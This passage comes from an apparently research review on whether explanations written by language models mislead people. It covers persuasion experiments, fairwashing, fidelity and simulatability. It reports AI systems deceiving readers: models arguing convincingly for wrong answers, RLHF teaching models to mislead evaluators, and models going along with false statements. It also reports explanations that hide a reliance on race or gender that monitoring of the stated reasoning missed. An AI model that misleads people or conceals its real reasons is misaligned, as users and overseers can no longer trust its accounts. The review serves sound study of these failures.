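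Liu and colleagues measured choices instead of ratings. People answered two-option quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. Those working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, who also earned money for succeeding, accuracy was 78.0% when they argued for the right answer and 62.4% when they argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. These effects are much larger than those in the 2024 experiment, and the measure matters more, but the persuaders could reply to objections, which a written explanation cannot do. People also became warier of the models, and their compliance with Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question.

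Readers' own knowledge seems to protect them from being misled. Fan and colleagues had a Llama model explain right and wrong answers in the same styles and asked 205 people how much they trusted each answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. When people said they based their trust on the explanation, it averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they said they based it on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. The researchers had discarded the least trustworthy-sounding explanations beforehand, so the nearly equal averages apply only to the more convincing ones. People also chose which reason to give, and those who knew the answer were probably more likely to mention their knowledge.

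*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations of an AI's predictions were. On average, explanations made people rely more on the predictions but did not change how accurate their decisions were. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or not given.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), machine-written explanations helped people notice errors. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions scored 48.5%, while those who also read explanations scored 72.5%. The explanation group corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, the highest rate of any group. One possible reason is that an LSAT question,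 unlike a question about what governments have too much of, contains what a reader needs to check an argument, so a bad explanation can reveal a wrong answer.

### Explainers with no instruction to persuade

Asking for an explanation of why an answer is correct implies that it is correct, even without an instruction to persuade. If the answer is wrong, the explainer can either accept that assumption or point out the mistake.

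*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used a request of this kind. It asked DeepSeek V3 to explain why answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were correct, without mentioning that half of them were wrong. People accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones without explanations, and 74.0% and 58.0% with them. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so the increase for wrong answers amounts to about four judgements in a hundred and could easily be chance. The explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, a difference the 2024 design could not have detected.

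Mathematical proofs provide a stricter test, because a statement is either provable or not. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked leading models to prove false statements and found that they consistently tended to go along with the request. It notes that models often write convincing but flawed proofs even of true statements, but it did not test whether people believed the proofs of false ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test in MathArena, a platform for evaluating language models on mathematics. A model gets the full two points only if it explicitly recognises that the statement is false, and one point if it neither does so nor fully goes along with the statement. A test of explainers could likewise score whether they tell the reader that the answer is wrong. The 2024 experiment could not measure this because its instructions ruled out such warnings.

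RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings, can also have this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, it made people more likely to approve of a model's output without necessarily making the output more correct. Evaluators made more mistakes and were often confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Models trained with a better reward signal misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original signal caused much of the problem.

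The 2024 experiment had no classifier to explain, and nearly all of the later evidence also concerns whether people accept wrong answers, not what they believe about a model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* offers a little evidence on those beliefs. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and a different model, V3, wrote explanations from the problem and the answer alone. Readers still said in 83% of cases that V3's text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning R1 wrote while solving the problem.

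## Explanations that match a model's outputs but hide what it relies on

An auditor can check an explanation of a model by comparing it with the model's decisions. If a lender's classifier is said to approve people with high incomes, the auditor can take a sample of applicants and check whether it approved those with high incomes and rejected the rest. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation, read as a rule, gives the same output as the model. High fidelity shows that the rule predicts the model's outputs for cases like those in the sample, but not that the explanation is faithful to what the model relies on, because two rules can use different features and still give the same outputs.

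### A loan classifier that uses only postcode

Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone from certain postcodes and rejects everyone else. Ninety-five percent of applicants either have a high income and live in an approved postcode or have a low income and live in a rejected one. A language model is given some applications and their outcomes, and writes that the classifier approves people with high incomes.

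This explanation has a fidelity of 95%, although the classifier never uses income. If an auditor checks 20 applicants at random, the chance of finding no mismatch is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The auditor would need 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single mismatch would still prove little, because people expect a one-line summary of a complicated model to fail sometimes, and an honest summary could have the same fidelity.

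The lender then opens a branch in a town where income agrees with postcode for only 60% of applicants. Neither the classifier nor the explanation has changed, but the explanation's fidelity is now 60%, so 400 of every 1,000 applicants get the opposite of the decision it would lead them to expect. The auditor who approved the classifier did the checks elsewhere. Twenty random checks in this town would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of finding no mismatch is about 1 in 27,000.

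A more informative check is to take an applicant from an approved postcode and change only the postcode. The classifier's output flips, while the explanation predicts no change. One such test reveals more than 20 random ones, but outsiders often don't have permission to run invented applications through the model. Without this test, a rejected applicant who believes the explanation may spend years trying to earn more, which wouldn't change the classifier's output.

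### Why perfect fidelity is not enough

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) define this problem mathematically. They divide features into desired ones, which people expect a model to use; prohibited ones, which people think it should not use; and neutral ones, which people don't mind either way. An explanation or a model is acceptable if it includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones.

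They assume that people will trust a model if its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity, and that people who could see inside the model would trust it only if the model itself were acceptable. An explanation is "potentially misleading" if these two predicted judgements differ. It is only "potentially" misleading because the definition relies on assumptions about people, which only a study of people can test.

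Their theorem is that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be potentially misleading. The proof is a simple example:

1. Every case has two numbers, one a desired feature and the other a prohibited feature, and the two are always equal.
2. The model outputs 1 if the prohibited number is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
3. The explanation states the same rule, but for the desired number.
4. Because the numbers are always equal, the rule and the model agree on every case, so fidelity is 100%.
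5. The model uses only the prohibited feature and the explanation mentions only the desired one, so people would trust the explanation and reject the model.

The explanation matches the model's outputs because the prohibited number can be inferred from the desired one. Checking more real cases would never show that the explanation is misleading, since the two numbers are the same in every real case.

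Features rarely match so perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a result for features that reveal the prohibited one only approximately. Suppose the best explanation of any kind disagrees with a model on 2% of cases. Suppose too that the best acceptable substitute for the model, which avoids the prohibited features, disagrees with the model on 3%. The explanation and the substitute can then disagree on at most 5% of cases. If allowing only acceptable explanations of the substitute costs another percentage point, some acceptable explanation disagrees with the substitute on at most 6% of cases, and with the original model on at most 9%. Readers who are satisfied with 90% fidelity would accept it. (The paper defines the cost of that restriction with the subtraction the wrong way round, but the result holds once this is corrected.)

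Leaving race out of an explanation therefore does little to lower its fidelity if other features, such as postcode, reveal race well enough.

### The study with law students

To test their assumptions about trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The students marked which of 37 features from American bail records a model should use and which it should not. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

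The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender, ignored the two desired features, and was right about 83% of the defendants they tested it on. It was made of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could find out what students thought of the classifier itself. They also had a program produce three explanations in the same format, telling it which features to include or leave out.

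Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
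| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that misleading explanations can increase trust by a factor of 9.8. This ratio compares the 88% in the last row with the 9.1% in the first. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the ratio does not measure how the same people's trust changed after an explanation. It also does not compare reading an explanation with having none.

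The exact ratio is unreliable because each group had only about ten people. The 9.1% is probably one student out of 11, and one more trusting student would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap between 9% and 88% is still hard to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons also fit the researchers' account, since most depended on whether race and gender appeared. However, the earlier survey had asked the same students which features a model should not use, which may have made them look for those features.

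All the students had read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw an explanation without race and gender still trusted the model. The six remaining students used an interactive version in which they could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense, because readers can recover the information that the explanation leaves out, though only if they think to ask about race.

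The program left out race and gender because the researchers told it to. Deliberately using this method to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

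### A system that can defend almost any decision

An organisation that explains its own decisions has a reason to make them look good. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) simulated such an organisation to see how many decisions it could defend. The simulation used the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS system had rated as low or high risk.

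Their program searched 4,937 of these records for groups of people who had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general. It defined the groups by up to three features, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, and never by age, sex or race. Each group was the basis for a justification of the form "people with this charge and this record reoffend more often than others". A defendant could check the claim against public records and find it true.

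The researchers then tried to justify decisions about the other 1,235 defendants. In 850 of these cases, or 69%, the program found one justification for "low risk" and another for "high risk". For example, someone with several earlier convictions may face a charge that usually goes with a low rate of reoffending, so the convictions support "high risk" and the charge supports "low risk". The program also tested so many groups, without correcting for the number of tests, that some of the differences would have looked significant by chance. A defendant who sees only one justification can't know how many others the program tried.

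Zhou and Joachims applied the program to four decision systems: COMPAS, one that sorted defendants by race, one that always correctly identified who would reoffend, and one that decided at random. The program could justify 88% of the race-based system's decisions, nearly as many as for COMPAS or the perfect system.

In Rudin's terms, these justifications explain the world and not the model, so they can be true whatever the decision system relies on.

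An auditor who sees many decisions together has a better chance. To measure how consistently each justification fitted the decisions, Zhou and Joachims counted how many of the defendants it could describe had received the decision it supported. They then repeated the count as an auditor might, with a program that could also use race.

| Decision system | Decisions the program could justify | Consistency without race | Consistency with race |
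|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
| Sorts by race | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect knowledge | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

When race is left out, the racist system's consistency of 62% is not far below the 67% for COMPAS. Any short justification will have exceptions, and Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold separating dishonest justifications from simplified ones. Adding race made the difference clear, because consistency rose by about 30 points for the racist system and by less than 2 for the others. A system that gave race less weight would be harder to detect. The auditor also needs to suspect race and have data on it, but does not need the organisation's explanations.

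This experiment had no human participants. Its assumption that a short, relevant and checkable justification would satisfy a defendant is plausible but untested.

### Whether language models can find the features a classifier uses

The bail explanations and the COMPAS justifications both came from programs designed to hide something. A language model that isn't designed to hide anything might produce a similar explanation if it is given only inputs and outputs and offers the usual reasons for the task. How often this happens depends partly on how well language models can identify a classifier's important features.

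*In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) reports encouraging results for GPT-4, which ranked features by importance after seeing how a classifier's output responded to 16 small changes to a case. One of the classifiers was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, so the researchers could compare the rankings with the true weights. GPT-4 matched them better than SHAP did, but the comparison is unfair to SHAP, whose contributions also depend on the values in the particular case. GPT-4 did about as well as LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one case, when LIME also had only 16 examples. With its usual larger sample, LIME matched the weights almost perfectly.

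The features in these experiments had names like A, B and C, so GPT-4 could not use general knowledge to infer which ones should matter. It sometimes replied that it did not have enough information. The researchers counted this as a bad reply, but a reader might prefer it to a confident guess.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real feature names in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), to predict which of 39,239 loans would default, using 24 features. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a borrower's details, the predicted chance of default and the actual outcome, and asked each for the four features that mattered most to the prediction.

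The language models' choices matched poorly with rankings computed from the classifiers. Depending on the language model, 6% to 20% of the features chosen for the logistic regression were in the true top four, as were 10% to 23% of those chosen for XGBoost. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give about 17% on average, so three of the six results were below chance. Giving the language models two worked examples raised the ranges to 18–52% for the logistic regression and 20–38% for XGBoost. When the researchers supplied the correct ranking and asked for a copy, the language models reproduced it in all but one of 3,000 attempts.

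Results below chance suggest that the language models chose features systematically, but on a different basis from the classifier. Geng and colleagues think the models relied on general ideas about credit risk. Part of the mismatch may come from the reference ranking for the logistic regression, which multiplies each feature's weight by the borrower's value for that feature. Unless the values are centred first, a feature with large values for every borrower can rank high even if it barely distinguishes one borrower from another.

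The contrast with Kroeger and colleagues' results is consistent with the idea that familiar names make language models more likely to guess. But GPT-4 also had much more evidence in the earlier experiment, since it was given the change in output for 16 nearby cases. An experiment that changed only the names would show which difference matters more.

More examples may not be enough on their own. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to work out hidden computer programs, rules for strings of symbols, and equations from examples of their behaviour. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, although it was given up to 100 and a statistical method kept improving with more. Of 20 failures on the programs, 17 involved needlessly complicated hypotheses, which the researchers link to false assumptions about the hidden system.

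GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own inputs and see the results. It did worse when it only read the results of an earlier run's tests, so some of the benefit came from testing its own ideas. GPT-4o is an old model and these systems were not classifiers of people, so the numbers may be different for newer models or for classifiers of people. Choosing the inputs would probably still help, since in the loan example the explainer could change the postcode while keeping income the same.

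*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that tests its own explanations of image classifiers. The agent proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, then generates or edits pictures to test the idea. Once it reaches a conclusion, it creates pictures with and without that attribute and checks whether the classifier's scores differ as expected. If they don't, it starts again. In one run, the agent concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by educational settings, but scores on the test pictures were highest when a child was playing with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation.

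The researchers tried the agent on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependence, and its accounts improved with successive rounds of testing. The agent also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relied on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. Such a detector could do well on ordinary street scenes but miss someone crossing elsewhere, much as the loan explanation fails in the second town. *UNMASK* (2026) takes a similar approach to text classifiers. A language model suggests superficial patterns that a classifier might exploit, and the system then edits texts to check whether the classifier depends on them.

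Both systems use a language model to generate guesses, then test them with experiments on the classifier and keep only those the results support. An explanation that a language model writes from a single input and answer has not been tested this way.

### Whether readers can detect a biased classifier

No published study appears to have tested whether people given explanations written by a language model can detect that a classifier relied on a spurious or protected feature. This would be the most direct test of whether such explanations mislead people about a model. The available evidence comes from studies that differ from this test in the explanation, the reader or the task.

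*DEXTER* (2025) uses a language model to write reports on the biases of image classifiers, but its participants rated and ranked the reports and did not have to discover a bias themselves. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), participants judged which of two hate-speech classifiers was less biased by gender. But they read a fixed sentence stating how often each classifier's decision stayed the same when the gendered words changed, which practically gave them the answer.

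In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether charts helped people detect bias. They analysed the responses of 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a deliberately biased classifier. For some participants, the classifier used the applicant's gender. For others, it used the applicant's university, which partly revealed gender because some universities were women's colleges. The charts showed how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and were faithful because the researchers computed them directly from the classifier's weights.

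Charts that showed gender helped people recognise that the classifier was unfair, but charts that showed the university instead had no significant effect on this. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who did not. They also became more accurate, but the researchers had built the same bias against women into the loan outcomes, so agreeing with the classifier counted as correct.

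This result shows a limit to what faithful explanations can achieve. A faithful explanation of the loan classifier in the earlier example would cite postcode, but a reader who does not know who lives where may see nothing wrong with that. Goyal and colleagues found that it helped to tell participants that the classifier was biased and which universities were associated with women. Participants who were told this and also had charts were more likely to see that the university-based classifier was unfair, and they approved more women.

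*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations of models that rely on irrelevant signals. In one of its studies, only some of the practitioners knew that such signals might be present. The explanations could reveal a visible signal if people knew about it beforehand, but were unreliable for finding an unknown one. Many of Ribeiro and colleagues' students spotted the snow in the wolf photographs without knowing what to look for, partly because snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf.

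Unlike these charts and highlighted images, a written explanation can leave out the evidence about the model altogether. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched automatically for features that affected language models' decisions but did not appear in their stated reasoning. Five of seven models favoured women in hiring decisions by a small margin, 3 to 5 percentage points, without mentioning gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed a model's hiring decision. Monitoring the model's written reasoning did not detect the bias. Both studies found the influence by changing a feature and comparing the decisions, which someone reading a single explanation cannot do.

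The closest test of how false written explanations affect readers used a language model as the reader. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow known rules based on one to four of ten features. They also trained some models to explain their decisions correctly and others to cite features the rule did not use. GPT-5.1 then tried to state each model's rule from ten of its decisions, with or without the explanations.

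The researchers scored how well the features GPT-5.1 named matched the real ones, counting both missed features and wrong ones. Correct explanations raised the score from 60% to 81%, and false ones lowered it from 64% to 56%. GPT-5.1 could have checked the false explanations against the ten decisions it was shown, and it probably did so to some extent, since they lowered its score much less than correct explanations raised it. People might be more suspicious than GPT-5.1, or less able to spot a conflict between an explanation and ten rows of data.

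## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

To measure simulatability, researchers show people or language models a model's answer with an explanation, then ask them to predict that model's answer to a related question. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's actual answer, even if that answer is wrong. These tests therefore measure whether an explanation misleads them about the model's behavior, but not whether it misleads them about which answer is correct.

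*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for the case the explanation covers. This can be too easy because, for example, an explanation of a loan approval usually reveals that the model approved the loan. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original case, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a different case. The main studies of written explanations use this form.

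### How to calculate the gain

Readers can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, since they still see the original case and the model's answer to it. The simulatability gain is what the explanation adds:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If readers already predict 90% of the answers correctly, no explanation can add more than 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

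normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

In their experiment, predictions of GPT-5.2's answers were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, which is a normalized gain of about 35%. A normalized gain of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, zero would mean that the explanations made no difference, and a negative value would mean that they made predictions less accurate.

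The two measures can rank models differently. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro produced a slightly larger gain than those from Gemini 3 Flash (8.1 points against 7.8), but a smaller normalized gain (28% against 31%), because Flash was easier to predict without them. The normalized figure also becomes unstable when a model is very predictable. An improvement from 98% to 99% is a normalized gain of 50%, although it affects only one prediction in a hundred.

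### The case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations help. They tested 18 language models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions with two possible answers. The questions came from seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. A test on heart disease went like this:

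1. A model read a description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer.
2. The researchers picked a second patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in one or two features.
3. Five language models, the predictors, each predicted what the first model would say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model gave its answer about the second patient, and the researchers checked the predictions against it.

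They did this for 7,000 pairs of cases. Taking the second case from real records avoids a weakness of earlier tests, which often inserted random words or had a language model edit the case. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to the breast-cancer data, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details.

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The result held when the researchers changed the set of predictors, reworded the prompts or used second cases that were more or less similar to the first. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for users were more informative than the models' full written reasoning, which was about five times as long.

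A normalized gain of 35% may also understate how good the explanations are. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so even a perfect explanation would leave some prediction errors. The researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 78%. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 36%, nearly half of that.

The normalized gain differed widely between topics. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of some small models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%.

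### When explanations misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, and most leading models had rates between 6% and 9%.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill the women. Someone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue straight again, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

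The stated principle is respectable and fits the first answer. It also leads the reader to think that gender made no difference, and only the second case shows that it did. But the example does not represent a general pattern of hiding such influences. When the task was to predict income, misleading explanations were more common when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

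The 6 to 15% figure may overstate how often explanations do harm, because it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway and cases that arise because the model's answers are partly random. It may also understate the harm, because it excludes explanations that mislead four out of five predictors.

### How well an outside explainer does

Any sensible explanation of a model's answer might help a reader predict what the model will do, even if the model didn't write it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to how the first model reached it. They used the three best models in each family.

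| Model family | Normalized gain from self-explanations | Normalized gain from outside explanations | Outside gain as a share of the self-explanation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that self-explanations did better in every model family, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically significant, but about nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on that knowledge.

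One of their examples illustrates the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short service, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable for either model. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors got a model's answer for this second employee right when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

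Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares several kinds of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations that the models wrote after answering improved the share of exactly correct predictions by only 3 to 4 points. Step-by-step reasoning that they wrote before answering improved it by 18 to 24 points, more than any other kind, including the quoted sentences. But the reasoning of one model also worked well for predicting another:

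| Model that GPT-5 mini had to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 points | 19.0 and 22.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 points | 16.3 and 17.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 points | 20.1 and 21.8 points |

Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and less from information about the particular model. Their method may have increased the benefit from task information. The prompts they print for GPT-5 mini contain the questions and answers but not the passage, so an explanation that quoted or summarised the passage could have simply helped it answer the next question. In one case, GPT-5 mini had to predict the model's reply to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. The model's reasoning showed that the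 passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. GPT-5 mini could have learned that fact about the passage by reading it.

A second test in the same paper supports this interpretation for the quoted sentences. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, either with or without their explanations, and then had it answer new questions without any explanations. The templates that quoted an influential sentence had helped GPT-5 mini considerably, but they changed the smaller model's accuracy by at most one point. Step-by-step reasoning still improved its accuracy, by 15 points when it imitated Llama and 3 points when it imitated Mistral.

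In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations may have improved predictions partly by reinforcing the model's original answer. Predictors were too quick to expect the answer to change. When it stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12 to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues see this as explanations correcting a bias. But any text that firmly supports an answer might make a reader expect that answer again, whether or not it gives the model's reasons. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case, would show how large this effect is.

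### Plausible guesses and odd models

An outside explainer can do nearly as well as the model itself if both treat similar factors as important. Language models are trained on much the same human writing, so they are likely to link chest pain to heart disease and low pay to leaving a job. Explanations based on these shared associations fail when the model being explained relies on something odd, such as the snow in the wolf photographs.

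A reader could guess the usual reasons for a model's decision without help, but is unlikely to guess an odd one such as postcode. An explainer that offers the usual reasons is therefore most accurate when the reader could have guessed them anyway.

An average gain in prediction accuracy can hide the fact that explanations make readers' predictions worse for some models. Suppose a lender has ten classifiers, nine of which rely on income and debts and one on postcode, and an explainer cites income and debts for all ten. For the nine, the explanations raise the accuracy of readers' predictions from 70% to 80%. For the tenth, they lower it from 70% to 50%. Average accuracy is then 77%, a normalized gain of 23%, which is within the range that Mayne and colleagues found.

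Their comparison with outside explainers also leaves out the hardest cases, which are the most unusual answers. Each outside explanation came from a model that had reached the same answer by itself, and the researchers dropped a question if no outside model gave the same answer. In ordinary use, an explainer that receives only an input and an answer has to explain even an answer it would never have given.

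The experiment also used only language models. A classifier such as the wolf detector learns only from its training examples, and nothing in that process favours reasons that people would recognise. Outside explanations might therefore work less well for such classifiers than for GPT-5.2 or Claude, but the experiment did not test this.

Some of its results fit the idea that explanations fail for odd models. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, behaved least like the others, since it gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset. Its explanations had the lowest normalized gain, 11%, and seeing one of its answers helped the predictors more than its explanation did. However, it was also the weakest at writing, so the low gain may have come more from poor explanations than from odd behaviour.

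Studies that deliberately look for unusual behaviour provide better evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, ordinary self-explanations failed to help any of the five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. The result held for both a small Qwen model and one roughly fifty times its size. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different.

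*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports an even worse result, with self-explanations misleading the predictor on a dataset of questions that contained hints. A model that follows a hint can easily give other reasons for its answer, and a reader who believes those reasons will expect the same answer when the hint is removed. On a second dataset, which tests for social bias, three models' explanations produced normalized gains of 1%, 5% and 10%.

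The same paper measured faithfulness on the second dataset in another way, by checking whether the concepts that the explanations presented as important were the ones that influenced the answers. The three models scored between 0.62 and 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Naming roughly the right influences was evidently not enough to let a predictor work out the next answer. For example, an explanation may mention age without making clear at what age the answer would change.

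All of these predictions came from language models. A language model that tends to answer like the model it is predicting can often predict correctly by working out the question itself and ignoring the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns about. Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation removes much of this effect, but the gain still depends on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained 11 or 12. Normalizing the figures narrows the gap, to about 23% for the strongest two and 33 to 36% for the others. It isn't clear which of these predictors a human reader would resemble.

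### What happened when people made the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently, to predict GPT-4's answers. In each trial, participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For example, GPT-4 said no when asked whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The follow-up was whether you could if someone modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In a second round, participants saw the questions again, along with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

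Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The researchers evaluated 700 predictions in each round, so the improvement amounts to about 15 more correct predictions. If the two rounds were separate random samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten. The rounds used the same questions, which makes a small difference easier to detect, but only if few predictions changed. A net improvement of 15 would be statistically significant if fewer than about 60 predictions had switched between right and wrong. Even that threshold is too lenient, because predictions by the same person or about the same question are not independent. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement or with an improvement of several points. Hong and Roth describe the gain as modest and acknowledge that the small sample limits what the study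 can detect.

The results varied with the type of follow-up question:

- When language models had written the follow-ups, accuracy was 53.3% without explanations and 53.0% with them, barely better than tossing a coin.
- When the follow-up changed a condition that the first answer depended on, as in the Oscars example, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. People would have done better by tossing a coin.
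- When the follow-up added some context, replaced a word or changed a quantity such as "all" to "some", accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. In these cases people could often succeed by expecting the same answer again.

The rise in confidence is much too large to dismiss, but its cause is less certain. The round with explanations always came second, so people may have felt surer partly because they had already thought about the questions. That could also have contributed to the small improvement in accuracy.

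The participants' written comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. It helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 later applied. One participant read that American schools offer free or cheap lunches to eligible students and used this to predict the next answer correctly. In other cases, people relied on a detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive story that can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

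Language models seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. Hong and Roth gave two LLM judges the same kind of task, and explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the judges could decline to predict, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose.

Counting declined predictions as wrong accounts for much of the difference. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on follow-up questions written by GPT-4, its accuracy rose from 47.6% without explanations to 80.7% with them. But the share of cases in which it made a prediction also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. Its accuracy on the predictions it did make rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of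 33. The same adjustment reduces GPT-4.1's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7.

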